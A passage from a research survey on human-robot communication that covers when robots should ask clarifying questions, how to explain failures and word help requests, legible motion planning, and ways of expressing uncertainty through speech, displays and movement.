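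*CLARA* recommends building the habit of clarification into the training of VLMs, because they tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Another possibility is to leave the decision to an explicit calculation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) introduces REVOIR, which estimates what the person might want and asks only if:

expected value after asking − cost of the question > expected value of acting now

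Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching the right mug and none for the wrong one, and loses 1 point for asking a question. If two mugs are equally likely, acting now earns 5 points on average and asking earns 9, so the robot asks. If one mug has a 95% probability of being right, acting earns 9.5 points on average, so the robot acts. REVOIR also accounts for corrections. If the person can easily send the robot back for the other mug, so that a wrong first choice still earns 8.5 points, acting earns 9.25 points on average even when the mugs are equally likely, and the robot acts without asking.

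REVOIR addresses a weakness of choosing questions by how much information they provide, as Terashima and colleagues' system does. An informative answer can still make no difference to the task. REVOIR succeeded more often with fewer questions than several alternatives, including a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. However, it needs a list of things the person might want, which a plain VLA can't supply.

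### What a helper needs to know

When a robot asks for help, the helper needs to know what is wrong, which object or place is involved, and what to do about it. Even a well-timed request is of little use if it only announces that the robot has a problem. People who know the robot well can often fill in some of this, but a visitor can't.

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which information helps people without technical training work out why a robot failed and how to fix the problem. They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had made no mistakes without explanations. The others watched a simulated robot try to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and get stuck, for instance because the object was hidden or too far away. They had to identify the cause and a solution, first without an explanation and then with one of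 five levels of information.

| Information given | What the robot reports when an object is hidden |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Failed action | It couldn't find the object |
| Failed action and reason | It couldn't find the object because something hides it |
| Last successful action and failed action | It finished scanning this spot but couldn't find the object |
| All of these | It finished scanning this spot but couldn't find the object because something hides it |

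People were better at identifying the cause when the explanation gave the reason than when it left the reason out or when they got no explanation. Giving the reason also helped them choose a solution, but the only significant advantage there was over no explanation. Explanations that included the last successful action also did better than none. Explanations that combined everything had the best results, but with only 13 to 15 people in each group, the study can't establish that the last successful action adds much once people know the reason.

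The full explanation made the clearest difference to people's choice of solution when the fault was inside the robot, where they couldn't see it. People may need less explanation when they can see the problem, such as a cereal box in front of the bowl, than when the robot has a software fault.

Das and colleagues also trained a small network to write the full explanations from the robot's internal data, such as its distance from the object and the status of each action. They trained it on 60 failures in the simulated kitchen and tested it on 12 in a simulated office. On average, the trained versions of the network produced exactly the right explanation 81.8% of the time. In a second study with 41 people, the explanations from the best version worked about as well as handwritten ones, but their advantage over no explanation was not quite statistically significant for choosing a solution. The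 researchers had picked that version based on its results on the same office failures, so it might do worse elsewhere.

### Choosing words that the listener will understand

These explanations give the cause of a problem and leave the person to work out the solution. When the robot has identified the help it needs, it can ask for it directly, and the main difficulty is wording the request so that people carry it out correctly.

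In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied this problem with a team of robots that assembled IKEA tables. Before and after each step, software compared the positions of the parts with what the plan required. If, for example, a robot wasn't holding a table leg when it should have been, the software used a prepared list to find an action a person could take to fix the problem. The system still had to turn that action into a sentence.

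Robots that follow spoken commands use a model that goes from words to actions, by estimating how well a phrase fits each object, place or movement. Tellex and colleagues ran such a model in reverse. They started from the action that they wanted, generated many possible sentences from a simple grammar, and scored each one by how likely a listener was to arrive at that action:

score = fit between the sentence and the intended action / total fit between the sentence and all possible actions

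Suppose a robot needs the white leg on the black table, and another white leg is on the floor. "Give me the white leg" might have a fit of 0.9 with both legs, for a score of 0.9/1.8, or 50%. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might have a fit of 0.8 with the right leg and 0.1 with the wrong one, for a score of 0.8/0.9, or 89%. A robot that considered only the fit with the intended leg would choose the shorter sentence, because 0.9 is more than 0.8, and the listener would have to guess which leg it meant.

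In an online test, people saw a picture of a scene with a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| How the robot chose its words | Example | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0% |
| Fit with the intended action only | "Give me the white leg" | 52.3% |
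| Likelihood of being understood | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | A full sentence that also states where to put the leg | 94.0% |

The request "Help me" did no better than chance. The method that modelled the listener did best of the automatic ones, but still fell 30 percentage points short of sentences the researchers had written and refined. The method's grammar had few words for locations, and many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it. A current language model could suggest far more varied sentences, but the robot would still have to check that the one it picks doesn't also describe the wrong leg.

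The researchers then had 16 people help the real robots while assembling furniture of their own. Eight of them heard only "Please help me", and the other eight heard requests from the new method. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* reports these results:

| Measure | "Please help me" | Specific request |
|---|---|---|
| Help given without any errors | 57.1% | 77.6% |
| Problem solved within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80.0% |
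| Average time to help, apart from handing over parts | 33.3 seconds | 25.1 seconds |

Only the improvement in error-free help was statistically significant. People could try several things within the minute, so even a vague request often led to the right action eventually. People who heard the specific requests also rated the robots much better at communicating what they needed. One person in the other group complained that they couldn't tell which robot had the problem.

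It was a small study, and the experimenters had to step in 34 times to prevent damage or get the software out of a loop. Half of the 102 requests were to hand a part to a robot, which people found difficult even after practice. Some people also responded with questions, which the robots couldn't answer. A robot with a language model could at least reply if it had the relevant facts.

*Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* presents a later method that lets requests refer to the past as well. The robot can ask for the cup that was on the dining table earlier and is now beside the oven, which helps if there are two cups by the oven and the person remembers moving one.

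### Getting the facts from the robot's data

Tellex and colleagues had tracking cameras and a list of everything that could go wrong, but a robot in a home has to work out what happened from its own data. REFLECT, a system from 2023, condenses a robot's sensor records into a written summary, which a language model uses to explain the failure and plan a correction. The explanation therefore misses any detail that the summary leaves out. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) points out that turning images into symbols can lose the fine visual cues that reveal a subtle failure.

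*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) shows images directly to a VLM, as a single picture combining important moments in the task from several camera angles. The VLM first decides whether the current step succeeded and, if not, writes a short explanation.

To train it, they used software to spoil successful simulated demonstrations in seven ways. The software might leave out the command to close the gripper, loosen the grip partway, rotate the hand wrongly, swap the order of two steps or send the arm to the wrong object. Because the software had caused each failure, it could supply the correct explanation. This produced over 49,000 examples from 79 tasks without anyone labeling them.

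AHA did better than GPT-4o and five other models at recognizing and explaining failures, including failures of real robots, which it had never seen in training. When Duan and colleagues fed its explanations into three systems that plan or train robot behavior, task success was 21.4% higher on average than with GPT-4 models. Those explanations went to software, though. One explanation in AHA's training data is that the gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle, which a planning program can use but which wouldn't tell a visitor what to do.

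Successors to AHA try to widen the range of failures that a robot can describe. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* criticizes earlier trained models for assuming a fixed set of failure types, and treats the explanation as open-ended text. *ProTracer* (2026) adds readings from the robot's own body, such as joint positions, which can reveal problems that the camera misses. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) diagnoses failures when two robot hands use a tool together. All of them depend on correctly judging whether the task has failed, and *FailBench* (2026) measures how reliably VLMs do that.

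### Rewriting "I need help"

Suppose a robot has to put a blue bowl in the microwave. It has opened the microwave door, but the bowl is out of reach at the back of the counter, next to a white bowl. It says "I need help" to a visitor who has just walked in and has never seen the robot before.

The visitor can't tell what the robot is trying to do. "I can't pick up the bowl" names the failed action, but there are two bowls, and the problem could be a weak grip. "I can't reach the blue bowl" gives the reason and identifies the object. The visitor might now pick up the bowl and hold it out to the robot, the kind of handover that people struggled with in the IKEA study. So the robot should also ask for a specific action: "I can't reach the blue bowl. Please slide it to the front of the counter."

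The robot could add that it has already opened the microwave. Das and colleagues found that people benefit from hearing about the last successful action, but they didn't test how long an explanation can be before people stop listening. Here the visitor can see the open door, and mentioning it wouldn't change what they do with the bowl, so the robot can leave it out.

If the robot misdiagnoses the problem, it may ask for the wrong help. The network that Das and colleagues trained often confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others. If the robot has made that mistake here and the white bowl is actually blocking its gripper, the visitor might slide both bowls forward together and leave the robot stuck again. The request "Please slide the blue bowl to a clear spot at the front of the counter" would solve the problem in either case.

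## Motion that shows what the robot is about to do

A robot could move so that a bystander at the microwave can easily tell early on where its arm is going. It could also announce every reach, but this would soon become tiresome.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion so far. (An arm can also express doubt, for example by hesitating, but legibility concerns only the goal.)

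The two properties can conflict. Suppose two bowls stand side by side at the far end of a counter. People expect an efficient robot to reach straight for its target bowl, but the straight paths to the two bowls run close together for most of the way, so the expected motion reveals the goal late. If the arm first swings out to the right, an onlooker can rule out the left bowl sooner, but few people would have predicted the swing.

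### A model of the observer

To plan a legible path, software needs an estimate of what the observer believes at each moment. The usual model assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. For each possible goal, it calculates how much effort the robot would have wasted if it were heading there:

extra cost = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal

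P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−extra cost)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 100%. A goal becomes less probable if the motion looks like a wasteful way to reach it.

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), the bowls are at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), and the observer scores paths by their length and initially considers both bowls equally likely. Each bowl is 4.12 units from the start. At (0.5, 2), the hand is halfway along the straight path to the right bowl. It has travelled 2.06 units and is 2.50 units from the left bowl, so reaching the left bowl this way would take 4.56 units, 0.44 more than the direct route. The observer therefore gives the right bowl a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.44), or about 61%.

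Now suppose the hand goes by way of (1.5, 2) instead.

| Position of the hand | Extra distance if the goal is the right bowl | Extra distance if the goal is the left bowl | Probability of the right bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), on the straight path | 0 | 0.44 | 61% |
| (1.5, 2), on the detour | 0.44 | 1.58 | 76% |

The detour is wasteful for either bowl, but much more wasteful for the left one. It raises the observer's certainty from 61% to 76% and makes the whole path about 11% longer.

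The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole path, giving more weight to early moments. In the example, checking at heights 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 3, 2 and 1 gives the straight path a score of about 59% and the detour about 69%.

Wider detours bring diminishing gains. A path through (5, 2) would raise the probability to 86% but would be more than twice as long as the straight one. No detour could raise the probability above 88%, because the distances to the two bowls never differ by more than two units.

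In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly shifts it to raise the legibility score. They used a cost based on squared speed. With that cost and two goals, further exaggeration always raises the score, so the planner could push the path outward forever. They therefore limited the path's cost.

### Legible motion from learned policies

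That planner needs someone to specify the cost function that observers expect the robot to minimize. Many current policies learn from demonstrations instead, and researchers have adapted one type, the diffusion policy, to produce legible motion. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise from them step by step until they form a short sequence of movements.

Bronars, Cheng and Xu (2024), in *Legibility Diffuser*, changed only the sampling. They trained an ordinary diffusion policy on people's demonstrations and hid the goal in some of the examples, a common technique that teaches the network to predict noise without a goal too. When the robot runs, the network makes three predictions at each denoising step, and software combines them:

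guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction for the target − αw × prediction for the other goal − (1 − α)w × prediction without a goal

The weight w sets how strongly the movement avoids looking like a reach for something else, and α sets how much of that guidance comes from the other goal. The best values of α were close to 1. Strong guidance throughout the movement often took the arm into situations unlike its training data, from which it couldn't recover. The software therefore reduces w after each batch of movements. In the tests on a real arm, w started at 5 and halved each time.

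Bronars and colleagues had the robot reach for one of two blocks. They scored each path by its distance from the other block, giving more weight to early moments. A score of 1 matched the best demonstration. On the real arm, the policy scored 0.68 with guidance and 0.42 without it, and succeeded in 97% of runs either way. In simulation, it scored 1.14 with guidance and 0.77 without it, and never failed.

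They also tested longer kitchen tasks, where a robot can reveal its goal by handling the most informative object first. In the hardest version, guidance raised the score only from 0.22 to 0.26, while going straight to that object would have scored 0.73. None of the demonstrations went straight to that object, and the policy can do little more than select the most revealing behavior in its data.

A robot doesn't always need the most legible path, so *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets a user choose how legible the path should be each time the robot moves. The researchers generated curved paths to each goal, scored them, and ranked them from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). They then trained one diffusion model to draw a path with a requested rank and another to turn that path into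 movements.

Their score assumes a simpler observer, who considers only the hand's current distance from each goal. If this observer's probabilities follow a bell curve one unit wide around each bowl, the figures in the worked example become 73% and 95% instead of 61% and 76%. The hand positions haven't changed, so the computed probability depends on the assumed observer as well as the motion.

At the most legible setting, the method matched Legibility Diffuser. For one of the two blocks in a simulated 3D task, their distance scores were 3.88 and 3.85, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion policy, and all three always reached the target. Lower settings produced steadily more ambiguous paths. In Shi and colleagues' formula, a setting of 0 corresponds to the middle of the ranking. They describe this setting as the most predictable, but the middle path need not be the one people expect.

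In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) had the robot exaggerate its motion only when its goal might be unclear. They froze a trained diffusion policy and added small networks that adjust its middle layer. They trained one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth. To choose between them, the system draws an ellipse around the robot's hand and its target. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path.

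The table gives their results for reaching toward blocks in simulation. Both measures are relative to the demonstrations, and higher is better. Separation is the distance from the other block, again weighted toward early moments.

| Policy | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
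| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned policy | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the style-conditioned policy achieved about half of Legibility Diffuser's gain in separation and lost less than half as much efficiency. In clear scenes, it was the most efficient of the three. The comparison depends partly on tuning, because Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser and choose its settings. Their style-conditioned policy also worked in a demonstration on a real arm, although it, like the unmodified policy, needed about five seconds of computation.

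None of these three studies asked people what they thought the robot would do. Bronars and Xu (2023), in *Legible Robot Motion from Conditional Generative Models*, reported that a forerunner of Legibility Diffuser was 76% more legible than a standard model, but that figure was also a computed score. Distance from the other block is a rough substitute for an observer's judgment, because a robot that began by backing away from both blocks would score well.

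### What people infer from the motion

Exaggerating a robot's motion stops helping people identify its goal well before it stops raising the legibility score that the formulas compute. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people online, and 297 gave usable answers. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving toward one of two goals and stopped it once they felt sure which goal it was. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right one scored more the earlier it came. The researchers compared the most predictable path with six legible ones, whose cost limits ranged from 10 to 320.

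All the paths with a limit of at least 20 did significantly better than the predictable one. The average score peaked at a limit of 40. With the widest path, people tended either to guess right away or to wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore showed 90 people only the first half of a path and asked them to guess its goal. People were more confident and more often right with a limit of 40 than with the predictable path or a limit of 320. With the widest path, they were also significantly more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. That path had a higher computed legibility than the one with a limit of 40, so a higher score for a learned policy doesn't guarantee that people will find its goal clearer. Legibility Diffuser's score of 0.89 could mean that its motion is clearer to an onlooker than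 that of the style-conditioned policy, which scored 0.70, or that its motion is exaggerated enough to look like a malfunction.

Watching a video is also easier than working beside a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several colored cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three types of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which reached the cup without collisions but could twist and turn on the way.

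Collaboration was most fluent with legible motion. In one photographed example, a participant had already started on the order while the arm was still moving legibly, but was still waiting at the same point in the predictable motion. Functional motion hurt coordination and made the joint task less efficient. Some people thought the robot was searching for something or trying to deceive them.

Two design choices affect how far these results apply. The researchers used the least legible functional path from a small set, so a typical functional path might have done less harm. They also gave every movement the same duration, so the longer legible path took no more time than the direct one. A robot already moving at its top speed would arrive later by the legible path, and the team would save time only if the person's earlier start more than made up for the delay.

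Some people with motor impairments share control of a robot arm with software. They steer with a joystick, and the software infers which object they want and helps move the arm toward it. The user can't see what the software has inferred, so they may keep steering when they could let go. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay and had the arm choose movements that bring it closer to the inferred object and would be unlikely if the user wanted a different one.

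They first tested this with 20 people who moved a dot toward one of two close targets on a screen. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and participants said which target they thought the software had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility. Average ratings of the collaboration were about the same for moderate and strong legibility (7.00 and 6.95 out of 10), and some participants found the stronger version too assertive.

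Another 15 people used a joystick to make a real robot arm reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The extra second is probably worth it for someone who finds the joystick tiring, but it would be harder to justify for an arm that sorts parts all day with nobody watching.

### Passing people in a hallway

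When a robot and a person move toward each other, the person may know where the robot is going but not which way to step. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this with 45 people in a hallway two meters wide. Each person walked back and forth past a wheeled robot, which signaled differently in each of five rounds.

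The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the two were already on course to pass at least 0.8 meters apart. They also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did.

| What the robot's motion signaled | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| A passing side, reinforcing the one already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% |
| A passing side, based on the person's predicted choice | 1.16 s | 19% |
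| A passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

Signaling the destination was no better than signaling nothing. The most legible path to the end of a hallway is already the straight one, so the robot came straight at people. Signaling a passing side helped even when the side was random, which suggests that people benefited from the signal itself and not only from the robot choosing the polite side.

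The time measure doesn't directly show what people inferred, though. It depends on how both the robot and the person move, so a robot that moves aside early improves it even if the person has understood nothing. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, people gave similar answers for all five versions. The better evidence is that they changed speed less abruptly when the robot signaled a side than when it signaled its destination.

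Goyal and colleagues repeated the test with 45 other people who were listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Encounters were still settled earlier with the two adaptive versions (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach) than with the version without a signal (0.81 seconds). The distracted participants rated all three about the same, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit. The robot moved at only about a third of walking speed and met one person at a time, so the results could be quite different in a crowded corridor.

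### What legible motion assumes

The robot needs a list of the goals that the observer has in mind. In the hallway, it was wrong to list the two ends, and the two passing sides were a better choice. In a kitchen, a VLM could list the objects on the counter, but if it missed a third bowl to the right, a swing to the right would point the observer toward that bowl instead of the intended one. More goals also leave less room for exaggeration. With three bowls in a row, Dragan and Srinivasa's planner reaches straight for the middle one, because a swing to either side would suggest one of its neighbors.

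The observer must also be able to see the difference. In the worked example, the detour moves the hand one unit to the right. Someone facing the counter sees this clearly, but someone at the counter's right-hand end looks along the line of that movement and mainly sees the hand come closer. Goyal and colleagues describe planners that account for the observer's viewpoint or keep the revealing motion within view. Such a planner needs the observer's position, and a path that is clear to one observer may not be clear to another across the room.

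Real observers may not reason as the model says either. The model compares only the listed goals, so it can't represent an observer's suspicion that the robot is broken or heading for neither goal. For a whole arm, people might also expect a certain elbow position or a human-like reach. Dragan and Srinivasa warn that their cost function for efficient motion may not match those expectations, especially for robots that don't look human. Observers may also be inattentive, which Goyal and colleagues' version of the model represents by dividing every cost by a number. If that number is 2, the 61% and 76% in the worked example drop to 55% and 64%.

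Exaggerated motion also takes up more space. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle, their planner tried to distinguish the goals by moving the path closer to the obstacle than people would expect. On a crowded counter, a wide swing might knock over a glass. If the bowl holds hot soup, the robot should probably take the path farthest from the bystander, even if that path leaves its goal ambiguous.

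Legible motion shows which goal the robot has chosen, even if the choice is wrong. A person who sees the arm swing toward the wrong bowl can therefore stop it sooner. In shared control, however, the arm also takes more authority as its confidence rises. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the software was confident and wrong, and they note that this kind of assistance could make the mistake more noticeable and harder for the user to ignore.

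### From small policies to VLAs

Shi and colleagues note that researchers have also used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, to produce legible motion. But apparently nobody has yet shown legible motion in a large VLA. The diffusion policy that Jacquet Crétides and colleagues froze has about 70 million parameters, compared with 2 billion for the small VLM in *Ask-to-Clarify*. The diffusion policy also receives the positions of the goals as numbers, whereas a VLA receives an image and an instruction, neither of which lists the goals that an onlooker might be considering.

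Legibility Diffuser's sampling method might carry over to VLAs that generate movements by diffusion. The VLA could predict noise for "pick up the right bowl" and for "pick up the left bowl", and software could steer the movement away from the second. But this works only if the two predictions differ. If they are identical and α is 1, the terms with the weight w cancel out and the guidance has no effect. Jiang and colleagues found that VLAs often went for the usual object when the instruction named another one, so such a VLA's two predictions might differ very little.

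The training data could be another obstacle. Bronars and colleagues trained their policy on demonstrations that included wide swings. Someone operating a robot to collect data for a VLA usually has no onlooker to inform, so they have little reason to swing wide when reaching for the bowl.

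## Expressing doubt and inability in words, displays and movement

Legible motion shows a robot's goal but not its state, such as doubt about the goal, a search for more information or inability to finish the task. A robot that swings its arm wide to show that it is reaching for the right-hand bowl makes the same movement whether it is 51% or 99% sure that the person meant that bowl. Someone watching can keep out of the arm's way but has no particular reason to check whether it is heading for the correct bowl.

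A robot that can't tell which of two bowls a person wants, for example, can express its uncertainty in words, on a display or through movement, but each of these leaves out some information.

| Channel | How the robot could express its doubt | What the person may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | "I think you mean the plastic bowl, but I'm not sure" | How strong the doubt is |
| Display | Both bowls on a screen, with a percentage for each | Anything, if they aren't looking at the screen |
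| Gaze or gesture | Turning its camera from one bowl to the other | How strong the doubt is |
| Speed and pauses | Reaching slowly and stopping halfway | What the doubt is about |

### Putting doubt into words and numbers

Speech can carry the most detail, but people disagree about what probability words mean. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, had 297 native English speakers translate 16 phrases, such as "likely" and "almost no chance", into percentages and back. Some phrases stood alone and others described a car journey. When the researchers used a phrase to predict the percentage a person would give, they were more than ten points off about one time in five. People reliably distinguished only between better and worse than even odds.

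Official definitions vary too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviews suggest each person uses such words fairly consistently, but people differ widely. A robot might therefore learn how its owner uses "likely", but that wouldn't help it with a visitor.

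These phrases are too coarse for many decisions about help. In the earlier example of a robot that might drop a bowl, asking saved time on average whenever the chance of a drop exceeded about 8%. "Unlikely" usually corresponds to 30% or less, so the robot could say "I'm unlikely to drop it" whether the chance was above or below that threshold.

Bartneck and Moltchanova recommend adding a number and avoiding negatives. In one of their models, "probably not" corresponded to 30% when it described a journey and 70% when it stood alone, perhaps because some people took it to mean 70% certainty that something would *not* happen. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues point out in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that people often ignore separate guides to the phrases, so providing one may not help much. It is probably best to put the number in the sentence itself, as in "There's a 20% chance I'll drop it."

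A language model that chooses the words may also misjudge how the listener will interpret them. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* found that GPT-4 failed to predict how people would rate the ambiguity of such phrases. Newer models may do better, but an engineer can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary software insert the number.

A screen can show numbers without interrupting anyone. A robot using KnowNo could display the plastic bowl at 48% and the metal bowl at 34%. But those figures can be badly calibrated, so showing the two bowls without percentages would be safer.

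Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) note in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* that people have to look at displays and may have to interpret statistics, which is difficult when their attention is on a physical task. A robot arm already moving in front of them can express doubt without an extra device.

### What a pause suggests

People read doubt into a robot's timing even when nobody designed the robot to express it. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed people a robot arm carrying a cup along the same path with different timings. To avoid suggesting an answer, they first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words, and many used words like "cautious" or "hesitant".

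Another 40 people then rated fast and slow versions, with and without a pause. The pause made the robot seem less confident, less competent and less natural. Higher speed made it seem more confident, but this effect was smaller, and speed had little effect on how competent it seemed.

Zhou and colleagues explain the effect of a pause with a model of the observer. The observer assumes that a robot perceives its surroundings better when it moves slowly or stands still, and that it chooses its timing to keep this cost low:

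cost = k × duration + 1 / final precision

Precision measures how exact the robot's knowledge is, and k is the penalty for each second. Suppose a confident robot starts with a precision of 1 and a doubtful one with 0.5, and standing still for one second adds 1 to either robot's precision. The pause lowers 1/precision from 1 to 0.5 for the confident robot, a drop of 0.5, and from 2 to 0.67 for the doubtful one, a drop of 1.33. If k is 0.6, only the doubtful robot gains by pausing, so an observer who sees a pause infers doubt.

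Across eight timings, the fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the same model to random data, the correlation averaged only 0.3, so flexible fitting alone doesn't explain the match with real ratings. They had not yet used the model to generate new timings and test them on people.

A robot can also express doubt by accident. If it stops to compute its next movement, it may look hesitant when nothing is wrong.

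Other researchers have deliberately made robots hesitate. Bector and colleagues describe work by Moon and colleagues, who derived an acceleration pattern from people's hesitant reaches and reproduced it on a robot arm competing with a person for the same object. In a later version, the arm stopped and yielded in a human-like way, which helped the robot and the person settle these conflicts without speech.

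### Commitment and vigilance

A robot may pause because it is gathering information, wavering between two actions or about to give up, and the pause alone doesn't show which. *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, from July 2026, tries to distinguish these states using two dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1. Commitment is how strongly the robot moves toward or away from its goal. Vigilance is how much of its movement goes into checking and gathering information.

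Bector and colleagues define the dimensions with terms from Laban Movement Analysis, a system for describing human movement:

commitment = c₁ × weight + c₂ × time

vigilance = v₁ × flow − v₂ × space

Each term also ranges from −1 to 1, and each pair of coefficients adds up to 1. Strong, sudden movement has high commitment, while tightly controlled movement with wandering attention has high vigilance.

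To apply this to an arm, the researchers split the hand's velocity into two parts. Speed along the line to the goal expresses commitment, and sideways movement around the goal expresses vigilance:

bearing rate = sideways speed / distance to the goal

If the hand is 50 cm from a bowl and moves sideways at 10 cm per second, its view of the bowl turns by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second.

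The split gives four basic movements, in which the hand approaches, pauses, retreats or probes. Probing means circling the object at a constant distance to view it from another side. A fifth movement, the twitch, uses spare joints and leaves the hand in place. A slow twitch looks like a tilt of the head, and a fast one looks like a shiver. The hand faces the object during every movement because the researchers expect people to see the hand as the robot's face and the camera on its wrist as its eyes.

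The researchers combined these movements to express four of the model's five states. Three movement experts first assessed a real arm. Then 55 people watched animated versions online and chose a label for each from "confident", "curious", "hesitant", "fearful", "none" and "other". The table gives the pure form of each state, but the videos showed milder mixtures.

| State | Commitment | Vigilance | Movement in the video | Chose the intended label |
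|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | −1 | Direct approach with one pause | 47 (85%) |
| Curiosity | 1 | 1 | Approach with two pauses and 20-degree shifts in viewing angle | 29 (53%) |
| Hesitance | 0 | 0 | Slow approach with five pauses and three retreats of 5 cm | 34 (62%) |
| Fear | −1 | 1 | Approach with four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 (69%) |
| Inactivity | −1 | −1 | None | Not tested |

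Participants chose the intended label most often for every video. Comparing their results with the 17% expected from random guessing among six labels makes them look better than they are, because participants saw all four videos together and could work out some labels by elimination. Their own descriptions, written before they saw the labels, are better evidence. The most common words were "confident", "curious", "confused" (for the hesitant arm) and "scared" (for the fearful arm).

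Thirteen people mistook the curious arm for a hesitant one, and fourteen mistook the hesitant arm for a fearful one. These mistakes matter to anyone who would act on the signal. For example, a hesitant robot may need an answer, while a curious one is solving its own problem.

In a second test, people compared pairs of videos that differed in a single feature. Thirteen of the 20 changes had a significant effect on how strongly the arm seemed to express its state. Of the 55 people, 54 thought five retreats looked more hesitant than one. A shorter pause looked more confident to 46 people, and only two thought the opposite. But longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach made the arm seem both more hesitant and more fearful, so these features show a lack of confidence but don't distinguish hesitation from fear.

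Expressing hesitance is also slow. The hesitant arm paused five times, for 8.4 seconds in total, while the confident arm paused once, for 1.7 seconds. The extra time is about two-thirds of the ten seconds that a question took in the dropped-bowl example, and by asking, the robot would also tell the person what it needs to know.

The model's most uncertain state is inactivity, which involves no movement, so the researchers had nothing to show. A robot that is too uncertain to move therefore needs a light, a screen or a voice to signal its uncertainty.

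### Attempting a task that the robot can't do

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a method for using movement to show what is stopping a robot, such as a cup that is too heavy to lift or a locked door handle. Hesitation alone doesn't show this. If the robot just grips the cup and stops, an onlooker may not realize that it is trying to lift the cup, or may think that its software has crashed.

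When the robot gets stuck, it makes what the researchers call an attempt. Its hand stays in place while the rest of the arm moves the way the hand would have moved. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the hand holds on while the elbow rises. If a shelf won't budge, the hand stays against the shelf while the robot's body moves forward.

Software finds the attempt by optimization. It scores how well the movements of the elbow, shoulder and base match the movement that the hand can't make:

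match = length of the part's movement × length of the intended movement × (cosine of the angle between them)ᵏ

It then looks for a smooth motion with a high total match that keeps the hand in place and avoids collisions. The higher the exponent k, the more direction matters. Suppose the hand should have risen 10 cm. An elbow that rises 10 cm scores 100 for any k. An elbow that moves 14 cm at an angle of 45 degrees scores 99 if k is 1, but about 50 if k is 3. A k of 1 made the elbow twist inward in the lifting task, so Kwon and colleagues used 3 in their user studies.

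Simpler ways of imitating a successful movement gave confusing results. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift made the elbow go down. Copying how each part of the arm would move in a successful push made the robot swing to the left.

The researchers tested different speeds and numbers of repetitions on two groups of 60 people. A fast attempt followed by a slower return worked best, and three repetitions were clearer than one. In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks. Half saw the attempts, and half saw the robot repeatedly move its hand back and return to where it had got stuck.

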